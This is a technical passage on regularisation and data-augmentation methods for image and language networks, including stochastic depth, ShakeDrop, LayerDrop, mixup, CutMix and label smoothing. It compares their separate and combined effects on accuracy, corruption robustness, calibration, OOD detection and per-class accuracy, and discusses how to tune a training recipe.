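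Deep transformers can be hard to train without stochastic depth. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) cites a finding that going from 12 to 36 blocks, with the learning rate and weight decay unchanged, can reduce accuracy by about 10 points. Stochastic depth can prevent this drop, and so can LayerScale, which multiplies each block's output by learned factors. But the same paper reports training 48-block transformers with neither addition and no large drop in accuracy, using various other learning rates and weight decays. So a failed run without stochastic depth may only need a different learning rate or weight decay.

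### ShakeDrop: disturbing a block instead of removing it

ShakeDrop makes the same random choice for each block but does something else with the blocks it selects. It multiplies the block's change by a random number $\alpha$ when computing the prediction, and uses a different random number $\beta$ when computing the gradient:

$$y = \begin{cases} x + F(x) & \text{with probability } 1-r \\ x + \alpha F(x), \text{ with } \beta \text{ replacing } \alpha \text{ in the gradient} & \text{with probability } r \end{cases}$$

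With $\alpha = \beta = 0$ this is ordinary stochastic depth. For networks whose blocks end in batch normalisation, Yamada and colleagues recommend drawing $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If the input is 3, the change is 1 and $\alpha$ is −0.6, the output is 2.4, so the block subtracts from the input instead of adding to it. For standard residual networks they keep $\alpha$ at 0. The prediction is then the same as with stochastic depth, but the skipped block's weights are still updated because $\beta$ lets part of the gradient through. At test time, both settings multiply the change by $1-r$.

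The deliberately wrong gradient is meant to keep training from settling in a poor solution, but it can also ruin training. When Yamada and colleagues disturbed every block at every step, a network that normally had an 18% error on CIFAR-100 ended with 78%. Leaving each block undisturbed part of the time made training stable, and ShakeDrop then usually reached a lower error than stochastic depth. Unlike stochastic depth, ShakeDrop does not save time, because the computer has to evaluate $F$ for the disturbed blocks too.

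### Shorter and faster language models

In language models, researchers skip layers during training mainly so that they can remove some afterwards. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, which skips each transformer layer with the same probability, usually 0.2. After training, one can delete layers to get a smaller model without retraining, and deleting them at regular intervals worked nearly as well as searching for the best ones to delete. On several text-generation tasks, the shortened models did better than models of the same size trained from scratch. A transformer trained without LayerDrop did poorly when layers were deleted.

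The drop rate that matches keeping $k$ of $N$ layers is $1 - k/N$, which is 0.5 for cutting 12 layers to six. Fan and colleagues found that models could lose more layers than this formula suggests and still work well, and recommend 0.5 only for very small final models.

LayerDrop also worked as a regulariser. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, it lowered a 16-layer model's perplexity from 18.7 to 18.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A translation model with 12 encoder layers failed to train without LayerDrop, but with it the model outperformed the six-layer version.

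LayerSkip aims to speed up a language model while keeping all its layers. The model drafts several tokens using only its early layers, and the remaining layers then check all the drafts at once and correct the first mistake. This works only if the early layers produce usable predictions, so Elhoushi and colleagues skipped later layers more often than earlier ones during training and also trained the early layers to predict the next token. When they continued training Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the highest drop rate was only 0.1, which skips about 1.4 layers on average. Much of the effect may therefore come from the extra training on next-token prediction in the early layers.

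When the model stopped after layer 16, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.1, compared with 1,900 for the original model. Generation was 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, depending on the model and task. But the complete model sometimes became less accurate, and checking the drafts can't correct this because the complete model does the checking. For Llama 3 8B, the complete model's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.5% on a broad knowledge test and from 54.2% to 45.0% on school mathematics problems.

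### Corruption robustness and calibration

These experiments provide almost no direct evidence that stochastic depth by itself improves corruption robustness or calibration. The image experiments by Huang, Hayou, Yamada and their colleagues measured performance on unaltered images. The DeiT III and ConvNeXt recipes combine stochastic depth with strong augmentation, so either could explain a good ImageNet-C score for one of those models. Tolerating missing blocks is also different from tolerating blur, which alters the input to every block.

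The closest evidence comes from studies of other problems. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) classified sonar images of the seabed, always testing on a location absent from training. They report that DropPath by itself improved their large models. Every test location was new, so the results can't distinguish a general gain in accuracy from better handling of unfamiliar places. Müller and colleagues report that stochastic depth calibrated object detectors slightly better than dropout did, but they kept skipping blocks at test time and averaged several predictions. In *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025) tested a special schedule for skipping blocks against adversarial attacks, not corruptions.

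Anyone who wants to use stochastic depth to improve corruption robustness or calibration should therefore tune the drop rate first, then test for that improvement directly. A rate too high for the network's depth could hide a benefit.

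## The methods side by side and in combination

Most of the experiments described so far compare one method with ordinary training, and each uses its own network and settings. Chun and colleagues trained the same network with Cutout, mixup, CutMix, ShakeDrop and label smoothing, alone and combined, and ran the same tests on every version. They presented the work at a workshop in 2019 and posted the paper in 2020, so the training recipes are old. It still seems to be the most relevant test of how these methods combine, because it covers attacks, corruptions, occlusion, calibration and OOD detection.

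The CIFAR-100 experiments used PyramidNet-200, a deep residual network that widens gradually from block to block, trained for 300 passes through the data. The ImageNet experiments used a 50-layer residual network. Every run included random crops and flips unless stated otherwise.

### Each method alone

These are the CIFAR-100 results in per cent, and lower is better in every column:

| Training | Clean error | FGSM error | Corruption error | Occlusion error | ECE | OOD detection error |
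|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 16.45 | 84.20 | 45.11 | 72.19 | 8.00 | 18.05 |
| Label smoothing | 16.73 | 82.82 | 46.50 | 74.40 | 2.51 | 17.59 |
| ShakeDrop | 15.08 | 77.91 | 44.37 | 78.69 | 8.01 | 19.76 |
| Cutout | 16.53 | 91.07 | 51.65 | 27.00 | 7.67 | 28.73 |
| mixup | 15.63 | 63.85 | 42.81 | 56.80 | 7.89 | 39.09 |
| CutMix | 14.23 | 88.88 | 49.83 | 32.16 | 4.92 | 10.95 |

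Every method worsens the result in at least one column. Cutout lowered occlusion error from 72.19% to 27.00% but raised corruption error from 45.11% to 51.65%. Error rose most on noise, by 15 points, and by about 4 or 5 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions.

The occlusion test suits Cutout unusually well. The black test square is 16 pixels wide, and Yun and colleagues, some of whom also belonged to Chun's group, used the same network and trained Cutout with squares of that size. CutMix's 32.16% is more impressive because its training images contained no black squares. Yun and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks with holes of many sizes, and with the border covered instead of the centre. CutMix again came close to Cutout, while mixup helped only slightly.

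Mixup was the only method that clearly reduced corruption error, but it made out-of-distribution (OOD) detection much worse. Yun and colleagues report an AUROC of 49.3% for mixup, no better than guessing, compared with 87.3% for ordinary training and 94.4% for CutMix. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the detector identified 11.8% of OOD images with mixup, 26.3% with ordinary training and 69.0% with CutMix.

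Those figures apply to one detector, which uses only the highest class probability. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of network or detector alone. They also found that strong regularisation, including mixup and CutMix, narrowed the range of the networks' scores, so the scores for ordinary and unfamiliar images overlapped more. CutMix's advantage on CIFAR-100 may therefore disappear with another detector or dataset.

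The calibration column should be read with similar care, because in the vein-recognition benchmark by Li and colleagues, all the mixup-based methods had a higher ECE than ordinary training, and many produced overconfident networks.

Crops and flips, which most recipes include by default, improved clean accuracy more than any method in the table. When Chun and colleagues removed them, clean error rose from 16.45% to 21.83%. CutMix, the best of the five methods on this measure, lowered clean error by 2.2 points.

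### Measuring an interaction

If two methods worked independently, one might expect their separate improvements to add up. The interaction is the combined change minus the sum of the separate changes. With $E_0$ for the error of ordinary training, $E_A$ and $E_B$ for the errors with one method and $E_{AB}$ for the error with both, it is

$$I = (E_{AB} - E_0) - \big[(E_A - E_0) + (E_B - E_0)\big] = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B + E_0$$

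Lower error is better, so a negative interaction means the two methods together did better than the sum of their separate effects, and a positive one means they did worse.

On CIFAR-100, mixup alone lowers clean error by 0.82 points and ShakeDrop alone by 1.37. If these effects were additive, using both would give an error of 16.45 − 0.82 − 1.37 = 14.26%. The measured error was 14.91%, an interaction of +0.65 points. On corrupted images, adding the separate effects gives 42.07%, but the measured error was 40.60%, an interaction of −1.47 points.

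The same calculation for all seven pairs gives these interactions, in percentage points:

| Pair | Clean | FGSM | Corruption | Occlusion | ECE | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup, ShakeDrop | +0.7 | +4.4 | −1.5 | −6.2 | −0.6 | −17.9 |
| CutMix, ShakeDrop | +1.0 | −11.8 | −5.7 | −2.8 | −2.5 | +7.2 |
| Cutout, ShakeDrop | +0.8 | +3.9 | −0.9 | −7.3 | −1.1 | −10.9 |
| mixup, label smoothing | 0.0 | −6.6 | −2.0 | −1.4 | +12.8 | −10.1 |
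| CutMix, label smoothing | +1.0 | −13.5 | −0.2 | +1.3 | +8.5 | +3.1 |
| Cutout, label smoothing | −1.2 | −11.9 | −4.3 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −10.4 |
| ShakeDrop, label smoothing | −0.3 | −13.4 | −2.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 | +6.3 |

A pair of methods can have a negative interaction and still perform worse than ordinary training. Mixup with ShakeDrop has by far the most favourable interaction for OOD detection, but its detection error is 22.92%, compared with 18.05% for ordinary training. Adding ShakeDrop reversed most, but not all, of the increase in error from mixup. Summing the methods' separate changes can also give impossible predictions. For CutMix with label smoothing, the predicted ECE is −0.57%, although ECE cannot be negative.

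### What the pairs did on CIFAR-100

CutMix with ShakeDrop differed most from the methods it combines. CutMix alone raised corruption error to 49.83%, but adding ShakeDrop lowered it to 43.36%, slightly below ordinary training. The pair also kept most of the protection against occlusion (35.83%) and lowered the ECE to 2.46%. But adding ShakeDrop, a method that improves accuracy, eliminated CutMix's gain in OOD detection, raising the detection error from 10.95% to 19.82%.

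Label smoothing improved calibration when the labels were otherwise unmixed, but worsened it when mixing had already softened them. Adding it to mixup raised the ECE from 7.89% to 15.20%, because the network's confidence became too low. Adding it to CutMix raised the ECE from 4.92% to 7.91%. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes a related conflict, in which the versions of mixup training that do best on corrupted images can have much worse calibration.

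Label smoothing also lowered FGSM error in all eight comparisons on CIFAR-100 and all six on ImageNet. These reductions may reflect gradient masking more than real adversarial robustness.

Cutout with both ShakeDrop and label smoothing had the lowest clean error, 13.49%, and the lowest ECE, 1.45%. The low error is odd because Cutout with ShakeDrop had a clean error of 15.91%, worse than ShakeDrop alone, and label smoothing slightly raised the error of the ordinary network. Adding label smoothing to the other two methods lowered the error by 2.4 points. The three methods may work well together, or the run with only two of them may have done worse by chance.

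No combination came first on everything:

| Measure | Best training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | Cutout, ShakeDrop, label smoothing | 13.49% |
| FGSM error | mixup, label smoothing | 55.84% |
| Corruption error | mixup, ShakeDrop, label smoothing | 40.32% |
| Occlusion error | Cutout, ShakeDrop | 26.19% |
| ECE | Cutout, ShakeDrop, label smoothing | 1.45% |
| OOD detection error | CutMix | 10.95% |

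Chun and colleagues concluded that good combinations of methods that need little extra computation should serve as strong baselines, since they often did better than methods designed for a single problem. Parts of the comparison favour the combinations, though. For OOD detection, one of the specialised methods was a network also trained on house-number images as examples of unfamiliar input. Its clean error was 38.80%, more than twice that of ordinary training, which suggests that its training went badly.

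### The same pairs on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Chun and colleagues measured robustness but not calibration or OOD detection. The last column gives the mCE that the sum of the separate changes predicts:

| Training | Clean error | FGSM error | Occlusion error | mCE | Predicted mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.68% | 91.85% | 46.01% | 77.55% | |
| Label smoothing | 22.31% | 73.60% | 44.35% | 74.44% | |
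| ShakeDrop | 22.03% | 87.19% | 42.98% | 74.87% | |
| Cutout | 22.93% | 88.50% | 29.72% | 78.01% | |
| mixup | 22.58% | 75.60% | 44.20% | 71.88% | |
| CutMix | 21.60% | 69.04% | 30.09% | 78.29% | |
| mixup, label smoothing | 22.41% | 69.43% | 42.31% | 69.14% | 68.77% |
| CutMix, label smoothing | 21.87% | 67.41% | 31.51% | 76.55% | 75.18% |
| CutMix, ShakeDrop | 21.60% | 80.00% | 31.28% | 74.69% | 75.61% |
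| Cutout, label smoothing | 22.02% | 75.24% | 29.08% | 76.54% | 74.90% |
| ShakeDrop, label smoothing | 21.92% | 72.65% | 42.85% | 73.10% | 71.76% |

Some of the CIFAR-100 results recur. Mixup is the best single method against corruptions, Cutout and CutMix are the best against occlusion, and ShakeDrop removes the small increase in error that CutMix causes on corrupted images. But Cutout and CutMix raise the corruption error (mCE) by less than a point here, much less than on CIFAR-100.

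Mixup with label smoothing looks almost perfectly additive, with an mCE of 69.14% against a predicted 68.77%. The results for each type of corruption are much less tidy:

| Corruptions | Predicted error relative to AlexNet | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 71.59% | 65.36% |
| Blur | 77.16% | 82.95% |
| Weather | 55.56% | 53.37% |
| Digital | 71.51% | 73.94% |

Mixup and label smoothing together did 6 points better on noise than the sum of their separate effects and 6 points worse on blur, so the differences nearly cancel out in the average. On blur, the pair did slightly worse than mixup alone (81.49%), which makes it a better choice for noisy cameras than for shaky ones.

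(The paper labels the figures for the four groups as plain errors. Weighted by the number of corruptions in each group, they average exactly to the mCE, so they must already be divided by AlexNet's errors.)

The FGSM interactions change sign between the two datasets. Compared with the sum of their separate effects, CutMix with ShakeDrop did 12 points better on CIFAR-100 and 16 points worse on ImageNet, and CutMix with label smoothing did 14 points better and 17 points worse. CutMix alone raised FGSM error on CIFAR-100 and lowered it a lot on ImageNet. An interaction measured on a small dataset therefore predicts poorly how the same pair will interact on a larger one.

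The pattern is simpler for clean error on ImageNet, where all five pairs gained 0.5 to 1.7 points less than the sum of the two methods' separate gains. CutMix with ShakeDrop was no more accurate than CutMix alone. One would expect this if the methods mostly reduce the same overfitting.

### How much could be chance

Chun and colleagues give no error bars. An interaction is noisier than the results it comes from because it combines four measured errors. If each has a standard deviation of $s$ from run to run, the interaction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4s^2} = 2s$.

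The value of $s$ in this experiment is unknown. If it were 0.3 points on clean images and 0.6 on corrupted ones, the interactions would have standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.2 points. The interactions for mixup with ShakeDrop, +0.65 on clean error and −1.47 on corruption error, could then easily be due to chance, but the −5.7 for CutMix with ShakeDrop on corrupted images would be too large for that.

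The rows of the interaction table are also not independent, because every calculation uses the same ordinary network. If that network happened to do a point better than usual on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, all seven corruption interactions for that dataset would be a point too low. All seven are negative, but this is weaker evidence that combining methods helps than seven independent negative results would be.

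The clean errors are probably more reliable than the rest. Eight of them also appear in the paper by Yun and colleagues, who averaged three runs, and seven of those match exactly. Only the CutMix error differs, at 14.47% in their paper and 14.23% here. Using 14.47% would change the clean interaction of CutMix with ShakeDrop from +0.95 to +0.71.

### Methods the comparison leaves out

Chun and colleagues tested ShakeDrop instead of stochastic depth and Cutout instead of Random Erasing. They did not test plain dropout, and the only adversarial attack they used was FGSM.

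ShakeDrop's results cannot be assumed to hold for stochastic depth. Yun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200 with stochastic depth at a drop rate of 0.25 and got a clean error of 15.86%. This was 0.6 points lower than with ordinary training, while ShakeDrop lowered the error by 1.4 points. On ImageNet, the error was 22.46% with stochastic depth and 22.03% with ShakeDrop. Neither paper combines stochastic depth with mixing or erasing, so it is unknown whether stochastic depth would also undo CutMix's harm on corrupted images.

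Yun and colleagues did test a few other pairs on CIFAR-100, for clean error only:

| Pair | Predicted clean error | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout, mixup | 15.71% | 15.46% |
| Cutout, Manifold mixup | 16.22% | 15.09% |
| DropBlock, label smoothing | 16.01% | 15.16% |

All three did better than the sum, though the first difference is small enough to be due to chance. Yun and colleagues suggest that cutting a hole in a mixup blend leaves regions that are less ambiguous, which would make the blend easier to learn from.

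The closest evidence for plain dropout is Zhang and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 with randomly replaced labels. They put a dropout layer between the two convolutions in each residual block and tried drop rates from 0.3 to 0.7 with several strengths of mixup. Mixup with dropout did better than either method alone, so the two are compatible when many labels are wrong. The experiment did not cover corrupted images or calibration.

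### A newer test of 32 combinations

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with every combination of five methods: mixup, label smoothing, Gaussian noise on the input, reweighting of easy and hard examples, and a light form of adversarial training that uses images altered by three small PGD steps. They measured both error and ECE on corrupted images, but did not include CutMix, erasing, dropout or stochastic depth.

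These results are averages over 19 corruptions at severity 3, with the predictions from the separate changes:

| Training | Error | Predicted | ECE | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.8% | | 15.8% | |
| Gaussian noise | 24.2% | | 15.2% | |
| Label smoothing | 25.1% | | 14.9% | |
| mixup | 23.8% | | 10.3% | |
| Light adversarial training | 20.8% | | 12.8% | |
| mixup, label smoothing | 24.2% | 24.1% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
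| mixup, Gaussian noise | 22.8% | 23.2% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| mixup, light adversarial training | 18.1% | 19.8% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| mixup, label smoothing, light adversarial training | 15.7% | 20.1% | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Hanselle and colleagues trained six of the combinations with five seeds each, and the standard deviation of the error was at most 0.4 points. The interactions that involve light adversarial training are therefore probably real, while the effects of mixup and label smoothing, or of mixup and noise, appear to be additive.

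In Hanselle and colleagues' experiment, mixup with label smoothing did not cause the calibration failure that it caused in Chun and colleagues' experiment, for at least two likely reasons. Hanselle and colleagues used weaker label smoothing, moving at most 8% of the target probability, whereas Yun and colleagues moved 10%. Hanselle and colleagues also measured the ECE on corrupted images, where ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, so lower confidence does less harm.

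They also retuned the strengths for each combination, picking the best of eight settings by the loss on clean validation images. This is closer to what a careful user would do than keeping every method at its usual strength. But the interactions include the effect of the new strengths, so they are not directly comparable with those from Chun and colleagues' experiment.

Combining more than three methods didn't help. The best combination of three had an error of 15.7%, the best of four 15.8%, and all five together 16.3%. The best combinations all included light adversarial training, which made each pass through the data take about three and a half times as long. Adversarial training lowered the error on 15 of the 19 corruptions but raised it on fog and low contrast.

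Finding a good combination depended on the validation images, so someone who tunes only on clean images may miss the combinations that help most. When Hanselle and colleagues chose by results on clean images, the best combination had 24.0% error on corrupted images, barely below the 24.4% of the best single method. When they chose by results on types of corruption not used in the final test, the best combination had 14.8% error and the best single method 16.7%, with ECEs of 2.4% and 10.1% respectively.

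### Predicting whether two methods will add up

Two methods that look different can turn out to do the same thing. Hanselle and colleagues show this exactly for a linear model with squared error. Let $R$ be the ordinary loss and $\bar{r}$ the average residual, the difference between label and prediction. A mixed example's residual is the same weighted average of the two original residuals, and averaging its square over all pairs gives

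$$R_{\text{mixup}} = (1-2c)\,R + 2c\,\bar{r}^2, \qquad c = \mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]$$

If a model has a constant term, its residuals average zero at the best fit. Mixup then only multiplies the loss by a constant, so the fitted model stays the same.

Adding Gaussian noise to the mixed inputs contributes a penalty of $\sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$. Mixup shrinks the loss but not this penalty, so in this model, adding mixup to noise has the same effect as raising the noise variance to $\sigma^2/(1-2c)$. For $\alpha = 1$, $c$ is 1/6 and the variance is 1.5 times as large. However, no strength of label smoothing or noise alone reproduces the effect of combining those two.

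These equivalences do not extend to ordinary classifiers. Hanselle and colleagues construct a dataset of eight points on which mixup changes the model fitted with cross-entropy loss. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, combining mixup with noise did better than either method alone.

For image augmentations, *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* also uses the closeness of altered images to the originals to roughly predict how well pairs will work. Pairing AugMix, which produces many close images, with DeepAugment or style transfer notably improved robustness, but combining DeepAugment and style transfer helped little more than using one of them alone. The earlier ImageNet-R results for AugMix and DeepAugment fit this prediction. The error expected from their separate improvements is 52.8%, and the pair's actual error was 53.2%.

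The forecast depends only on the images a method produces, so it doesn't cover dropout, stochastic depth or softened labels. Strong augmentations do not always combine well. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* combines computer-generated training images with style transfer, and reports that the mixture works well with TrivialAugment but not with some other common augmentations.

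## Building a recipe: strength, model size, data and training length

Most of the comparisons so far used each method at its usual strength. Anyone training a classifier also has to choose these strengths, the network size and the training length, and the best value of each depends on the others.

### Why the best strengths depend on one another

In a linear model with squared error, Gaussian noise on the inputs and weight decay amount to the same penalty. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the loss is

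$$R(w) + (\lambda + \sigma^2)\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

so only the sum matters. Suppose the best sum is 0.3. Someone who tunes each method alone will choose 0.3 for both, and using the two together then gives 0.6, twice the best value. If weight decay stays at 0.2, the best noise variance is 0.1.

In deep networks, the methods only partly substitute for one another, because each discourages something different. But the network must classify all the altered versions of an image with the same weights, sometimes with units or blocks missing, and it underfits if it lacks the capacity to do so. Alterations also compound. If a crop keeps half of an image, CutMix replaces a quarter of the crop, and Random Erasing hides a fifth of the rest, only 30% of the original image is left.

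Weight decay often needs changing first. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), the paper that introduced DeiT, kept the architecture of the original vision transformer and added stochastic depth and augmentation, including mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing. It also lowered the weight decay from 0.3 to 0.05, because the old value made training worse. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.1%, although the learning rate and batch size changed too. In *How to train your ViT?* (2021), Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues also tried a lower weight decay because stronger augmentation may need it, citing *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), a study of training methods for residual networks.

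### Underfitting in the training and validation curves

Because of the random alterations, the training loss is a poor guide to underfitting. It is more informative to run the network on unaltered training images, with every unit and block active, and compare the result with validation accuracy. These figures are invented:

| Accuracy on unaltered training images | Validation accuracy | Likely problem | What to try |
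|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | Overfitting | Stronger augmentation or another method |
| 80% | 75% | Underfitting | Weaker settings, a larger network or longer training |
| 93% | 79% | Neither is severe | Small changes in strength |

The aim is high validation accuracy rather than a small gap. The network with the smallest gap in the table does not have the highest validation accuracy.

With overfitting, validation accuracy often peaks and then falls while training accuracy keeps rising. With underfitting, the two curves stay close together and level off at a lower accuracy than a milder recipe reaches. But most recipes lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end, which flattens the curves even if the network could have learned more. Only a new run with a longer schedule can show whether more training would help.

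A failed run gives little evidence of how much a method helps. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* describes runs that went well until nearly the end of training, when the loss shot up and became "not a number" because of low-precision arithmetic. With higher precision and the same random seed, the loss stayed finite but the network still did worse.

### Removing one method at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a complete recipe and train again. The DeiT paper did this with an 86-million-parameter transformer trained for 300 passes through ImageNet. The complete recipe reached 81.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

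Among its successful components, repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of each image into a batch, had the largest effect. Without it, accuracy fell to 76.5%. Removing RandAugment, which applies a set number of random transformations at a set strength, lowered accuracy to 79.6%.

Accuracy was 75.8% with neither mixup nor CutMix, and 78.7% or 80.0% with only one of them, depending on which. Each method alone therefore added 2.9 or 4.2 points, and the two together added 6.0, about one point less than the sum. Some overlap is to be expected, since both methods mix images and labels.

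Adding dropout lowered accuracy to 81.3%, but after further training on larger images, the networks with and without dropout both reached 83.1%.

Removing Random Erasing or stochastic depth left accuracy at 4.3% and 3.4%. These were failed runs, possibly because the other settings no longer suited the recipe, so they don't measure what either method contributes. A similar ablation gives more plausible figures. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in the appendix to *Tokens-to-Token ViT*, trained another vision transformer for 310 passes with nearly the same methods:

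| Removed | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.5% |
| CutMix | 80.6% |
| RandAugment | 80.9% |
| Random Erasing | 81.0% |
| mixup | 81.2% |
| Stochastic depth | 81.2% |
| Label smoothing | 81.3% |

Yuan and colleagues give no error bars. If their results varied as much as DeiT's, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the last three losses could easily be due to chance.

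These ablations measured accuracy on unaltered images only, so a method that looks dispensable in the table might still protect against occlusion or improve calibration.

An augmentation policy can also suit one architecture better than another. *DeiT III* built on the recipe that *ResNet strikes back* (2021) proposed for a 50-layer residual network, and introduced a simple set of alterations called 3-Augment. On a vision transformer, 3-Augment worked better than RandAugment, AutoAugment or TrivialAugment. On a 50-layer residual network, RandAugment and TrivialAugment did about as well as 3-Augment, and AutoAugment did better.

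### Augmentation, more data and longer training

Steiner and colleagues ran the most systematic of these studies. They trained vision transformers with 6 million to 307 million parameters, using 28 settings for each:

- seven levels of augmentation, from none to strong mixup with RandAugment
- dropout and stochastic depth, either both off or both at a drop rate of 0.1
- two values of weight decay

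They trained on ImageNet for 300 passes, and on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times as large, for 30 or 300 passes. Thirty passes through ImageNet-21k take about as much computation as 300 through ImageNet.

On ImageNet, almost every augmentation and regularisation method helped. On ImageNet-21k with 30 passes, almost all of them harmed every model except the largest. With 300 passes, they helped more of the models but still harmed the smaller ones. This fits the idea of limited capacity, since a small network that sees each image only 30 times is unlikely to overfit.

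Augmentation helped in more cases than the combination of dropout and stochastic depth, which almost always lowered accuracy on the larger collection. Steiner and colleagues always switched dropout and stochastic depth on together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

They then chose the best version of each model and trained it further on ImageNet at a higher resolution:

| Model | First trained on ImageNet, 300 passes | ImageNet-21k, 30 passes | ImageNet-21k, 300 passes |
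|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 74.6% | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| Small | 80.7% | 80.2% | 83.7% |
| Base | 81.6% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Large | 77.2% | 84.5% | 85.6% |

With the same amount of computation, training on ten times as many images made the two smaller models slightly worse and the large one 7 points better. Steiner and colleagues estimate that good augmentation and regularisation can help about as much as ten times more data. This has limits, because even with its best setting, the large model did worse than the small one when trained on ImageNet alone.

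Steiner and colleagues also found that validation scores could be misleading when choosing settings. They had set aside some of ImageNet's training images for validation, but ImageNet-21k contains those images, and large models had memorised them. Choosing the large model by its score on ImageNetV2, a separately collected set of photographs, raised final accuracy from 85.6% to 87.1%.

Longer training gives a network more time to learn from a difficult recipe. *Training data-efficient image transformers* compares 300 and 1,000 passes for versions of DeiT that also learned from another network's predictions:

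| Model | ImageNet, 300 passes | ImageNet, 1,000 passes | ImageNetV2, 300 passes | ImageNetV2, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 74.5% | 76.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| Small | 81.2% | 82.6% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Base | 83.4% | 84.2% | 73.2% | 73.9% |

The gains were about as large on ImageNetV2's new photographs as on the original test images. Those photographs differ only mildly from the originals, so the gains may not be as large on sketches or blurred images. With the DeiT III recipe, vision transformers kept improving beyond 400 passes through the training data and levelled off later than with the original DeiT recipe.

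### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Many people fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they continue its training on their own images. Steiner and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on about 3,000 photographs of pets and about 30,000 satellite images. Training from scratch never came near the fine-tuned models on the pets, however long it ran, and it came close on the satellite images only after a large search and about 100 times the computation.

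Extra augmentation and regularisation did not help during fine-tuning. These tests measured accuracy on images from the same source as the training images, so they don't show what augmentation does under a natural shift.

The sonar study by Moore and colleagues does include such a shift. They fine-tuned 14 ImageNet-pretrained models on sonar images from two locations and tested them on images from a third. The main score was average precision, which is high when a model ranks targets above other objects.

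Weight decay, DropPath and augmentation together improved the average precision of every model, by 3.7 to 18.1 points and by 10 points on average. Before that, every model had fitted its training images almost perfectly, so overfitting was a real risk. The published comparison of all 14 models switches the three methods on together, but results for two of them give some idea of what augmentation contributed:

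| Model | None of the three | Augmentation only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 75.9 | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | 78.6 | 79.1 | 84.4 |

Augmentation alone improved the transformer as much as all three methods together. It helped the convolutional network very little, so most of that network's improvement probably came from weight decay and DropPath.

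The reported gains are probably somewhat too large, because Moore and colleagues chose the settings using scores from the same three test locations. Their search for the DropPath rate may also have been too narrow, since nine of the 14 models did best at 30%, the highest rate tested. For the residual networks, the best rate fell from 30% with 50 layers to 10% with 152, contrary to the usual advice to raise it with model size.

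The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because augmentation might add little on familiar kinds of images and much more in a new location. But sonar images differ so much from photographs that the result is weak evidence about tasks such as fine-tuning on photographs and testing on sketches. For some models, pretraining mattered more than any of these methods. ConvNeXt-Base scored 19.7 when trained from scratch and 78.6 when it started from ImageNet weights.

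Someone fine-tuning a model for use under a natural shift should therefore compare mild and strong augmentation on images with that shift. A third useful comparison is to train only a new last layer and leave the pretrained weights unchanged. If full fine-tuning does better than this on ordinary images but worse on shifted ones, it has probably damaged something useful the model had already learned.

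### When the average improves and some classes get worse

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained 20 residual networks on ImageNet at each strength of random cropping. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. For 4.5% of the classes, a statistical test at 95% confidence rejected the hypothesis that cropping had helped. The share was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for a ConvNeXt. Weight decay and dropout, which don't alter the images, also helped some classes and harmed others.

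The effect can carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained a new last layer to recognise 10,000 species. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% when pretraining had included random cropping. This is an extreme case among thousands of classes, but a user who cares about that species would not see the problem in the average accuracy.

Part of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Many photographs show more than one object, and some classes are nearly synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, used newer labels that allow several correct answers for an image. With these labels, the average accuracy loss over the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and the strongest cropping gave the best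 accuracy for "barn spider".

When the harm to a class is real, augmented images from other classes often cause it. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but still have the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions behind the largest accuracy losses and found that 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow. The rest involved near-synonyms or objects that often appear together.

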